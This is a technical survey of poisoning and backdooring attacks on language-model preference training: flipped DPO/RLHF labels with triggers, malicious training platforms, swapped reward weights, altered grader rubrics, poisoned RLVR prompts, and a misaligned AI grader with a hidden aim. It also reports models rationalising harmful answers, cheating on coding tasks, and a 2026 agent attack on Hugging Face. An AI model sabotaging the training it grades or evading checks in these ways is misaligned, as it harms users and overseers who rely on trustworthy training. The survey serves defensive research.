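| 10% | 45% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | under 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | 99.8% |

A real language model has a vast number of possible answers, so each starting probability is the combined probability of all the harmful ones. With β at 0.5, a one-in-a-million answer needs a reward gap of about 6.9 to reach even odds. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2 is more than enough. As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was at the start. The reasoning runs that drop the KL penalty therefore lose the protection that a low starting probability gives.

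The formula also helps explain why poisoned supervised tuning, which raises the starting probability, makes the later attack easier, as it did for Baumgärtner and colleagues.

### What has to happen during reinforcement learning

The table gives the result of perfect optimisation. PPO may not reach it, because it learns from answers it samples from the policy, and an answer the policy never writes never receives a score. In the two-answer example, if the policy gives the harmful answer with probability *p*, the average push from the reward towards that answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the gap. When *p* is one in a million, the push is about ten thousand times weaker than when *p* is 1%.

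The number of triggered prompts matters for the same reason. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset, a poisoning rate of 5% puts about 2,100 triggered prompts into one pass of PPO. If the starting model complied with 1% of them and wrote one answer to each, it would produce about 21 harmful answers for the reward model to score highly. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it would produce about two. If it complied only one time in a million, the chance of at least one harmful answer among the 2,100 would be about 0.2%. Rando and Tramèr note that a higher poisoning rate helps the attacker in two ways, because it makes the reward model more confident in its mistakes and gives the policy more prompts on which it can receive the corrupted reward.

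A reward model's accuracy can also fall below chance without strongly influencing the policy. At 0.5% poisoning, the smaller reward model still preferred the refusal in 42.5% of triggered test pairs, so the rewards for and against refusing largely cancelled out. At 5%, it preferred the refusal in far fewer pairs.

The policy also has to encounter the trigger during this stage to learn the backdoor. A developer who keeps the trigger out of the prompts may get a clean language model even though the reward model is still corrupted. Another run with the same reward model but different prompts, a smaller β or a more compliant starting model could produce a language model with the backdoor.

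No one has a formula for how a flipped label changes the final policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) works out the first step, showing that the flip changes the pull on the difference between two scores by a fixed amount. In the earlier example of the two summaries, the pulls were 0.18 and 0.82 in opposite directions, a change of 1, and it would be 1 whatever the scores were. For DPO with a simplified, "log-linear" policy, the paper derives guarantees from this about what an attacker achieves. The guarantees don't extend to training with a separate reward model, where the result may also depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy.

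An attacker who controls the grader does not need to corrupt a reward model first. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that small amounts of poisoned data can implant backdoors in language models trained with verifiable rewards, where there is no reward model.

### PPO compared with DPO

DPO trains on the answers in the dataset, so the policy does not have to generate the harmful answer itself. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers the BadReward attack on image generators, describes the two methods as an explicit and an implicit path by which the same poisoned pairs affect the policy.

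The difference shows in the size of DPO's updates. Each pair pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down, with a weight of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of β/2. A poisoned pair therefore counts as much as a clean one, even if the policy would generate its chosen answer only one time in a million. By this reasoning, DPO should be easier to poison than PPO.

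Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data can plant a harmful backdoor in a model tuned with DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. They used the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr, added a trigger to some prompts and flipped the preference labels for those prompts. They then tuned 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5.

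The 0.5% figure depends on which pairs the attacker poisons. The researchers first trained a clean DPO model, then flipped the pairs in which its implicit reward most strongly favoured the chosen answer. The ratings below are for Llama 2 after five epochs.

| Poisoning rate | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen by the clean model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
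| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs at random had no visible effect, and the attack needed 4% or 5%, about the same as with PPO. Poisoning a selected 0.5% did about as much harm as a random 4%, but it had hardly any effect when training had run for only two epochs (2.09).

The headline comparison is between selected pairs in DPO and mostly random pairs in PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr's paper instead of running PPO themselves. They have reason to think selection helps more in DPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained little from choosing the pairs with the widest reward gap. But that test measured the reward model, so it does not show how much selection would help an attacker against a PPO-tuned policy.

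Dutta and colleagues ran both algorithms on the same data and found DPO only slightly easier to poison. That comparison is probably better evidence about the two algorithms than the contrast between 0.5% and 4%.

Selecting pairs also requires more of the attacker, who has to rank the whole dataset with a clean copy of the developer's model. A data supplier or training platform might be able to do this, but an annotator who sees one prompt at a time cannot. The best pairs also differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of the pairs in their top 0.5%, and Llama 2's top pairs had almost no overlap with either model's.

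Two of the study's other results fit the formula for the optimum. Lowering β made the poisoned models more harmful, and so did training for longer, although the formula doesn't describe how fast training approaches the optimum. Attacks without a trigger were much harder. On Mistral, even carefully selected pairs without a trigger did less damage than random pairs with one. This is probably because honest pairs never contain the trigger and so never contradict the poisoned ones, whereas a flipped label without a trigger conflicts with every honest label on a similar prompt.

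### Learning a preference without acting on it

DPO can also learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still produce a language model that seldom acts on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied BenchDoor, an attack in which someone offers developers training data that improves a benchmark score and also plants a backdoor. Most of their experiments used supervised tuning, where the attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs with 2% to 10% of the data poisoned. An appendix applies the idea to DPO.

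The trigger there was the topic of artificial intelligence. Whenever a user asked about it, the model was meant to express a negative view. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer was hostile to AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the hostility. These pairs made up 10% of the data.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
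| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new questions about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The first two rows compare the probabilities of two fixed answers. The last two count what the model writes when its output is unrestricted. DPO's loss depends only on the comparison, so it can fall even if the chosen answer never becomes likely. Suppose the hostile answer has a probability of one in a million and the neutral one has a probability of one in a thousand. If training leaves the first alone and cuts the second to one in ten million, the model now ranks the hostile answer higher but writes it as rarely as before. The probability lost by the neutral answer has gone to answers outside the pair. Supervised tuning instead directly raises the probability of the poisoned answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the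 low rates.

Other factors may also contribute to the shortfall. The researchers measured the ranking on training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts, so some of the shortfall could be a failure to generalise. The success rates also depend on how often the models were hostile to AI to begin with. Going from 1% to 30% multiplies the odds of a hostile answer by about 42, and going from 1% to 7% multiplies them by about 7. The same multipliers would have produced far higher success rates from a starting rate of 10%.

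The BenchDoor result is compatible with that of Pathmanathan and colleagues, because the experiments differ in almost every respect that affects the outcome. BenchDoor ran DPO for one epoch instead of up to five, used a topic instead of a fixed string as the trigger, and counted answers that showed the behaviour instead of averaging a harmfulness rating. It also ran each configuration only once, so the difference between 30% and 7% could partly be chance. Even the low rates are not very reassuring, because the poisoned Qwen model scored 18 percentage points higher on the helpfulness test than before DPO. A developer relying on this usual measure would have favoured a model that was seven times as likely to disparage AI as before.

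### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Most studies report one or two poisoning rates. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often DPO-tuned models mentioned a planted name, such as Tesla, when the prompt contained the trigger. They found what they call a log-linear relationship, in which the logarithm of the frequency *f* rises in a straight line with the poisoning rate *r*. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line was

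$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

With natural logarithms and *r* as a fraction, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the predicted frequency by about 4.2, from 0.06% without poison to 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raises the predicted frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change behaviour.

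The same arithmetic shows that the line cannot be a general law. For mentions of Trump by Llama-3-8B, the fitted equation gives an impossible frequency of 189% at a rate of 3%. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, it gives 6.5% at the same rate, but the benchmark's main experiment measured a rise of 65 percentage points. The equations are of little use for prediction, but the effect does grow more than proportionally with the rate over part of the range, so a test at 1% could look reassuring when one at 3% or 5% would not.

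Results vary even more when the poisoning rate is fixed. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of Anthropic's preference data and tuned 22 models on it. Averaged over four planted names, the rise in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rise was 2 points when the planted name was Trump and 78 when it was Starbucks. For Llama-3-8B, changing only the trigger increased the rise in mentions of Tesla from 5 points to 97. Triggers that fitted poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best.

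A second attack lowered the quality of answers on one dimension, such as helpfulness, by swapping labels in 5% of another dataset. Scores fell by between 13 and 33 points, averaged over four dimensions. As with the first attack, the effect varied by dimension, and honesty was much harder to damage than helpfulness.

The backdoor also affected prompts that did not contain the exact trigger. In one test, the poisoned prompts contained the year 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones contained 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 with the poisoned years, and to 28 and 32 with 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in the training data. The poisoning rate therefore does not measure how many inputs will set off the backdoor.

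### The share of poisoned examples and their number

All these rates are shares of a dataset. A developer can dilute an attack by collecting more honest data if the attack's success depends on the share of examples that are corrupted. If it depends on the number of corrupted examples, more honest data doesn't help, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more opportunities to insert them.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that outside RLHF, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough in every model, although the largest had more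 than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Supervised tuning gave a similar result. The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a trigger that switched the answer into German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes.

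Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, cut the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean training afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference training. A reward model also learns from labelled examples, so the number of poisoned pairs, rather than their share of the data, may well determine whether an attack on it succeeds. If so, the 212 pairs that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model might corrupt one trained on a million pairs, where they would make up about 0.02% of the data. If the share matters instead, the attacker would need 5,000 pairs. Nobody has run the experiment that would show which matters.

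The reinforcement learning stage is harder to predict, because the attacker's examples there are only prompts and the policy must generate the harmful answers itself. The only available evidence is that showing the policy 3% poisoned prompts twice worked less well than showing it 5% once, which suggests that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than their number. This evidence is weak, because repeating a prompt is not the same as adding a new one. For attacks without a trigger, the share probably matters more, because honest examples directly contradict the poisoned ones.

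### The choice of poisoned examples

Poisoning can have very different results even when the number of poisoned examples, the clean data and the trigger stay the same. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3-8B on many sets matched in this way, to make it refuse harmless requests, print a destructive computer command or agree to harmful requests. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which poisoned examples the set contained.

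A small model, trained on the results of a few hundred to a few thousand trial runs of tuning and testing, identified strong sets of poisoned examples by predicting each set's success from its text. The larger version of the experiment mixed five or nine poisoned examples with roughly a thousand clean ones. Randomly chosen sets succeeded 20%, 29% and 34% of the time on average in the three settings, while the selected sets succeeded 80%, 69% and 58% of the time.

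Picking examples for their individual strength was not enough, because examples interact. In a smaller version of the refusal setting, a set built up step by step had no effect with two examples, but succeeded 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the single best example had no effect. Removing one or two examples from such a set might therefore defeat the attack, but a developer could not rely on it.

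Muhamed and colleagues also doubled the clean data while keeping the selected poisoned examples. The attack's success rate fell to zero when each training step used the whole dataset, which seems to contradict the claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters. When each step used a small batch, as is usual for language models, some runs still reached 71%. This is plausibly because doubling the clean data halves the weight of the poison in every full-dataset step, whereas a poisoned example in a small batch keeps its influence on that step. This would fit Souly and colleagues' suggestion that a model must take a certain number of steps on poisoned data before it learns the attack.

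These were supervised attacks on small datasets, often repeated for 50 or 100 epochs, so the numbers do not carry over to preference data, though the problem they reveal probably does. In DPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the data, selected by a much simpler method, and got roughly the same effect as poisoning 4% at random.

### Whether any measured rate can serve as a safety limit

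None of these poisoning rates can serve as a safety limit, because the experiments show only that particular attacks succeeded or failed, not that every attack below a given rate would fail. Rando and Tramèr's 5% fairly describes random poisoning in one PPO set-up from 2023, but it was already too high as a limit for the same set-up with a second epoch or a narrower topic. Pathmanathan and colleagues' 0.5% is no better as a limit, since a longer search for pairs might produce an attack that works at a lower rate. BenchDoor's 10% result shows that an attack can also fall well short of full success at twenty times that rate.

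A successful attack establishes an upper bound on what an attacker needs under the same conditions. To state this bound, a paper should give the number of altered pairs as well as the percentage, along with β, the number of epochs, how the attacker chose the pairs and how often the starting model already showed the behaviour. Without that last figure, the percentages in different papers are hardly comparable, as the two-answer example shows.

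A developer could get a more relevant figure by poisoning a copy of its own dataset and running its usual training on it. That would settle the questions about the starting model, the prompts and the penalty. But the test would cover only the attacks the developer thought to try, so finding that they required corrupting 1% of the labels would not justify ignoring a contractor who supplied 0.5%.

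## Tampering with the reward after the preferences are collected

An attacker can corrupt the reward even when the preference dataset is clean. After the labels are collected, software reads them, trains the reward model, stores its weights and loads them again for reinforcement learning. If the grader is a prompted language model or a checking program, the scores also depend on a text file or a script. An attacker who can alter any of these doesn't need a dishonest annotator, and a developer won't detect the change by rereading the labels.

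### A platform that flips labels during training

Many developers tune models with ready-made software. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, considered what happens if that software is malicious. Their attacker builds a training platform, or modifies an open-source one, and adds a classifier that searches the user's preference data for a topic the attacker wants to target. If the classifier finds matching pairs, the platform swaps the chosen and rejected labels on some or all of them before it trains the reward model. Otherwise, the platform works normally.

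The simulated user wanted a language model that produced less hate speech. The researchers took 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, and their classifier labeled a quarter of them as containing hate speech. They flipped between 25% and 100% of the labeled pairs and trained two small reward models on the resulting data.

| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of the whole dataset | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
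|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 13% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

These poisoning rates are high, but a platform can easily reach them because it handles every preference pair. At the lowest rate, the GPT-2 reward model lost about one percentage point, which a user would hardly notice.

The overall accuracy also makes it hard to see how badly the reward models did on the targeted topic. If a quarter of the test pairs contained hate speech too, a reward model that reversed its ranking on all of them would have an accuracy of about 58%. DistilBERT came close to that when the platform flipped every matching pair, while GPT-2 seems to have learned the reversal only in part. Measuring accuracy on hate speech separately would have shown this directly.

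The evidence of harm to the language model is weaker. Entezami and Naseh found that the corrupted reward models gave higher scores to a set of texts related to hate speech, and took this as a sign that the models would encourage such content. But only differences between scores affect training, so a general rise is weak evidence of that. They also tuned three GPT-2 language models, with 117 to 762 million parameters, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. The scores generally fell, most clearly when the platform had flipped all the matching pairs. They did not count hateful answers, however, and the clean reward model ranked only about two in three pairs correctly.

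Checking the original dataset would not reveal the tampering, because the user's own copy never changes. A trial run on harmless data would also look normal, since the platform acts only when it detects the topic. To detect the tampering, the user would have to train a second reward model on the same data with different software, then compare the two on sensitive subjects.

### Replaced reward-model weights

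A reward model is stored as a file, and the reinforcement learning run may load it long after the developer tested it. Anyone who can write to the file in the meantime can replace it with a different model. Repeating the accuracy test would expose a replacement that reversed every ranking, but not one with a backdoor.

*BadGPT*'s attacker supplied a reward model of this kind, but made it by poisoning the training data. An attacker can also edit the weights directly. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes how an attacker with write access can add a mechanism that weakens a language model's safety behaviour when a trigger appears and leaves its ordinary usefulness intact. The same approach would probably work on reward models, since developers build them from language models.

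*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that the SafeTensors format protects against files that run malicious code when opened, but not against malicious behaviour in the model itself. Digital signatures would help expose substituted weights, but few developers use them.

The preference dataset would again look clean, since the attacker has no reason to touch it. A defender could still use it to train a fresh reward model to compare with the suspect file.

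### An altered grader prompt

Developers often revise the rubrics of prompted graders, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with them. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied an attacker who can edit only the rubric and cannot access the grader's weights or change the prompts or the answers it compares.

With the altered rubric, the grader must agree with trusted labels about as often as before on the benchmark that the developer uses to approve rubrics, but clearly less often on a different set of prompts, called the target. In one of the four pairings of benchmark and target that the team tested, the benchmark was Anthropic's preference data and the target was another safety dataset.

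With Qwen3-14B as the grader, rubrics that passed the benchmark reduced accuracy on the target by 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness in the worst cases. Language models tuned with DPO on the grader's labels acquired the same bias.

The edits were hard to recognise as sabotage because the model that wrote them had no instruction to do harm. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 examples of the grader's supposed mistakes and asked it to improve the rubric. On the target prompts, the "mistakes" were correct judgements. An attacker might therefore be able to get an honest engineer, or an automatic prompt-improvement tool, to make similar edits by supplying a few mislabelled examples.

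Ding and colleagues tried adding worked examples to the grader's prompt, combining several graders, and approving rubrics on more than one benchmark. Each reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Someone checking the original data would find honest human labels on the benchmark and unaltered prompts and answers everywhere else. Comparing the rubric with its last approved version would reveal the edit, but a reader could easily mistake it for an improvement. The surest way to detect the damage would be to have people label a sample of the target prompts and compare their choices with the grader's.

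Reading the pairs that the grader has labelled may not reveal its bias. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased AI judge can pass a behavioural trait to a neutral model through its choices alone, even though each choice carries only one bit of information. A reviewer could find each choice defensible and miss the pattern across thousands of them.

### Programs that check answers

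Replacing the grader with a program removes the rubric and the reward model, but an attacker can exploit even a program that works perfectly. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attacker adds about 200 prompts to a training set of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or coding problems, without changing the checking program.

Each added prompt combines a harmful request with a real problem that has a stored solution. The surrounding instructions are written so that a model that refuses the request also leaves the problem unsolved. The program checks only the solution, so it gives no reward for refusing and full reward for an answer that complies and solves the problem. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to requests containing the trigger, before and after training on mathematics.

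| Model | Before training | After clean training | After training with the added prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

Science and coding gave similar results. The average across all three subjects rose from 14% to 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline claim that safety fell by 73% on average. Mathematical accuracy and the safety score without the trigger both stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the cleanly trained models. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was also vulnerable, and it gave harmful answers slightly more often when it reasoned for longer.

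The number of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their share of the data. When the researchers changed the amount of clean data and kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed, the attack worked about equally well. This counts against the earlier suggestion, drawn from Rando and Tramèr's repeated prompts, that the share matters more in reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different graders and algorithms, so both findings could hold in their own settings.

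The attacker also had to choose the prompts carefully. The training algorithm was GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from it, so the researchers tested candidate prompts on other models and kept those where the results varied. When they skipped the check that an answer was harmful and correct, the attack's success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%.

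This attack puts the poison in the prompts used for reinforcement learning. It does not involve the preference dataset, the checking program works correctly, and the solutions are correct. Someone reading the prompts would probably notice the poison, because harmful requests are out of place among mathematics problems. According to the paper, the trigger, a long set of instructions, is also easier to detect than a single word.

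Sabotaging the reward program itself would be more direct. Research on accidental bugs suggests what could happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong answer every time, whereas random errors vary from one attempt to the next. A policy can therefore learn to produce the answer that the tests wrongly accept. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, so a developer could not tell from a rising reward that the reward program was sound.

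The damage also depends on whether the error makes the reward too high or too low. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built seven faulty checkers, each with one stage of the reward calculation corrupted, and compared training on them with training on an exact reward. In one set of experiments, the damage grew with the size of the error 2.3 times as steeply when the checker was too generous as when it was too strict. A saboteur would therefore presumably make the checker too generous.

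Checking the problems and their solutions would not expose a fault in the code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the program before training, which means running it on many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. It also recommends comparing the results with those of a stricter version. This advice concerns accidental bugs, and fuzzing might miss a deliberate one that only a secret phrase activates, because random inputs are unlikely to contain the phrase.

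### A grader that rewards harm only when a trigger is present

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a grader that rewards harmful answers when a trigger is present and penalises them otherwise. They compare it to an RLHF grader trying to sabotage the model it scores. The policy was gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's openly released 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. For the trigger, they used a style, rewriting the request as a formal mathematics problem with variables and constraints.

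Each training step used 64 prompts and 16 answers to each. The prompts came from 16 harmful requests, eight borderline ones and eight ordinary ones, each written once in plain words and once as mathematics. A language model gave each answer up to ten points for how fully it delivered what the user wanted, and the reward was the total divided by ten. For harmful requests in plain words, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward. A thorough harmful answer therefore earned +1 if the request was written as mathematics and −1 if it was in plain words.

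The researchers then tested the model on 313 harmful requests that had not appeared in training. The share of mathematical requests that received harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 steps and to 92% after 120. The share barely rose for plain requests, so an ordinary safety test would have found almost nothing wrong. Requests rewritten as programming tasks, a style not used in training, received harmful answers somewhat more often than before.

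Before this training, the policy already answered 8% of the mathematical requests harmfully. To test whether training depended on this, the team tried a trigger that had no effect on the original model, an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the paragraph and to under 1% without it. Training may have got started because the judge's scale could give a slightly higher reward to an answer only slightly more forthcoming than a refusal.

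Partway through that run, the model also gave harmful answers to as many as a third of the requests that didn't contain the paragraph. The penalty later suppressed these answers. A safety test at that point would have caught a problem that the same test missed at the end. The team did only one such run, so the pattern may not be typical.

There are no preference labels to check here. Someone reading the training prompts would see harmful requests, but safety training normally includes those. The fault would be visible in the high scores given to harmful answers to mathematical requests, or in the code that assigned those scores.

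### Whether good character protects a model

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a model with well-established values would resist a corrupted reward. They first trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution, a written description of how it should behave. The constitution required the model to avoid serious harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also included preferences for America and certain cheeses, which made it easy to measure whether the model had learned the constitution.

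This character training used synthetic documents about the rules, then example answers that followed them, and finally reinforcement learning with a judge that checked the model's answers against the constitution. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the mathematical requests. The researchers then applied the corrupted reward.

| Model | Reward on the other prompts | Before | 60 steps | 120 steps |
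|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Helpfulness | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained | Helpfulness | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Original | Constitution | 8% | 67% | – |
| Character-trained | Constitution | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 65% |

In the first two rows, character training delayed the harmful behaviour but barely reduced its final level. In the last two, the researchers still rewarded harmful answers to mathematical requests, but used the constitution to judge answers to all other requests. This slowed the change further. The 65% is an average over six runs, which ranged from 57% to 73%. It might have gone higher with more training, because the rates had risen steeply since step 60.

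The mixed reward is arguably more realistic, because an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have good reason to leave most of the scoring honest. A developer who examined those honest scores would see a grader applying the constitution.

The rule against harm did not cause the delay. Repeating the character training without that rule gave about the same result, 59% after 60 steps, compared with 55% to 64% for the models that had the rule. The delay may come from the lower starting rate, which was under 1% even without the rule. By the earlier formula, *p*(1 − *p*), the initial push towards harmful answers is at least five times weaker at a starting rate of 1.4% than at 8%, which would delay learning but not prevent it.

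Character training did change how the models reasoned before they answered. At the end of training, the models argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One model argued this because a shiv is "just a small weapon". A developer who monitors reasoning might catch a model doing this during training. Reminding the models of the constitution was less useful because most of the effect of the corrupted reward remained, although it reduced harmful answers in nearly every run.

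The reasons given for the rules made little difference to how harmful the trained models were. One version of the constitution stated the rules alone, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from the interests of the United States.

In a second experiment, models earned reward on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating. The researchers suggest that rewarding rule-breaking in training could be one factor in incidents such as the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights.

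Character training had more lasting effects on behaviour that the corrupted reward did not target. After the experiment with mathematical requests, the original model lied more often on an honesty test, while the character-trained models lied about as often as before. Some earlier studies may have found that character training survives later reinforcement learning because their rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. This evidence suggests that character training is a poor safeguard against a reward that directly opposes it, though it may limit the damage to other behaviour.

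The corrupted reward was also unusually strong. Harmful requests with the trigger made up 25% of every training step, compared with the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed. The researchers controlled the prompts as well as the grader, whereas an attacker who controlled only the grader would have to rely on triggers that occurred in the developer's own prompts. Khursheed and colleagues call the experiment very contrived and consider control over the reward a somewhat unrealistic assumption.

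All the results come from one model, and the researchers ran character training only once for each constitution. They trained LoRA adapters (small add-on sets of weights) instead of the whole model. A larger model's values might be harder to change, or it might learn the exception faster. No one has tested either possibility at the scale of the models that large developers release, so a developer can't rely on character training to make up for an unprotected grader.

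## Screening preference data before training

A developer can examine preference data and remove or correct suspicious pairs before a reward model learns from them. This costs less than testing a finished model, because finding poisoned pairs early saves a training run. Screening is the most direct check on annotators and data suppliers, but it cannot detect a replaced weights file or an altered rubric.

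A filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. A filter that flagged everything would have a perfect true positive rate but be useless, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

### Harmful text is not evidence of poisoning

Honest annotators of safety data also write harmful prompts, so a search for harmful text cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from theirs. In the earlier example about wrecking a neighbour's car, an honest pair and a poisoned one could contain the same request, refusal and compliant answer. They would differ only in the secret word at the end of the prompt and in which answer is marked "chosen". A filter for violent or toxic text detects neither difference. If the developer deleted everything the filter flagged, the reward model would have no examples left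 to learn from about which requests should be refused.

A narrower search would flag only the pairs in which the chosen answer is more harmful than the rejected one. This checks the label instead of the text, so a person or a model has to judge each pair again. It would also flag many pairs that were mislabeled by accident.

Rando and Tramèr warn that screening preference data could become even harder if developers automatically train on feedback from public chat interfaces, where millions of unvetted users can rate answers.

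### Three ways to look for unusual examples

Because harmful content doesn't reliably show which examples to remove, most filters look for examples that differ from what the developer expected. In 2025, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested three such filters in *Insider Training*, a non-peer-reviewed preprint from the London research programme LASR Labs.

In the first filter, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples together and lists any suspicious themes. It then checks each example in the full dataset against that list. The filter depends on the sample containing enough poisoned examples to form a pattern. If 500 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five.

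Word-frequency comparison needs a reference dataset that the developer knows to be clean. For each word *w*, the filter computes

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspected}})}{f(w, D_{\text{reference}}) + 1/|D_{\text{reference}}|}$$

where *f* is the word's share of all the words in a dataset. The small added term prevents division by zero when a word never occurs in the reference data. The filter removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above some threshold. To set the threshold, the developer runs the filter on another clean dataset and picks the lowest value that flags no more than a chosen share of it, such as 5%. An invented trigger word would get a high ratio. An ordinary word such as "how", which also served as a trigger in one of the earlier attacks, would not.

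Semantic clustering filters examples by meaning. A small language model turns each example into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter then compares the example's distance to its nearest neighbours in the suspected data with its distance to its nearest neighbours in the reference data. If the neighbours in the suspected data are consistently closer, the example probably belongs to a cluster that the reference data lacks, and the filter removes it. Poison on a single subject should form such a cluster, but poison that adds a trigger word to prompts on every subject may not.

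### A grader with a second, hidden aim

Draganov and colleagues tested the filters against an insider, who could be an employee or a misaligned AI system working as a grader. In their scenario, the developer wants to train Gemma-3-12B, an openly released Google model, to give shorter answers. The insider also wants it to express fondness for either turkeys or the United Kingdom.

During reinforcement learning, a simple function rewarded short answers. A hidden grader added up to one point for praising the target, subtracted up to one point for criticising it, and gave zero to answers that did not mention it. Another grader rewarded coherent writing, so that the policy could not earn points with nonsense.

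The hidden grader has no effect if the target never comes up, so the researchers also altered the prompts. They took 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and replaced a quarter of them with prompts meant to bring up the target, such as a request to describe a harvest feast. In another version, half of the prompts were existing Alpaca instructions related to the United Kingdom, including a question about a Harry Potter film.

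Before training, Gemma never named the target as its favourite animal or country, and it chose the target in about 20% of direct comparisons with alternatives. With a quarter of the prompts poisoned, after 120 training steps that figure passed 40%, the team's threshold for a successful attack. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, although the team had wanted the attack to preserve the model's abilities.

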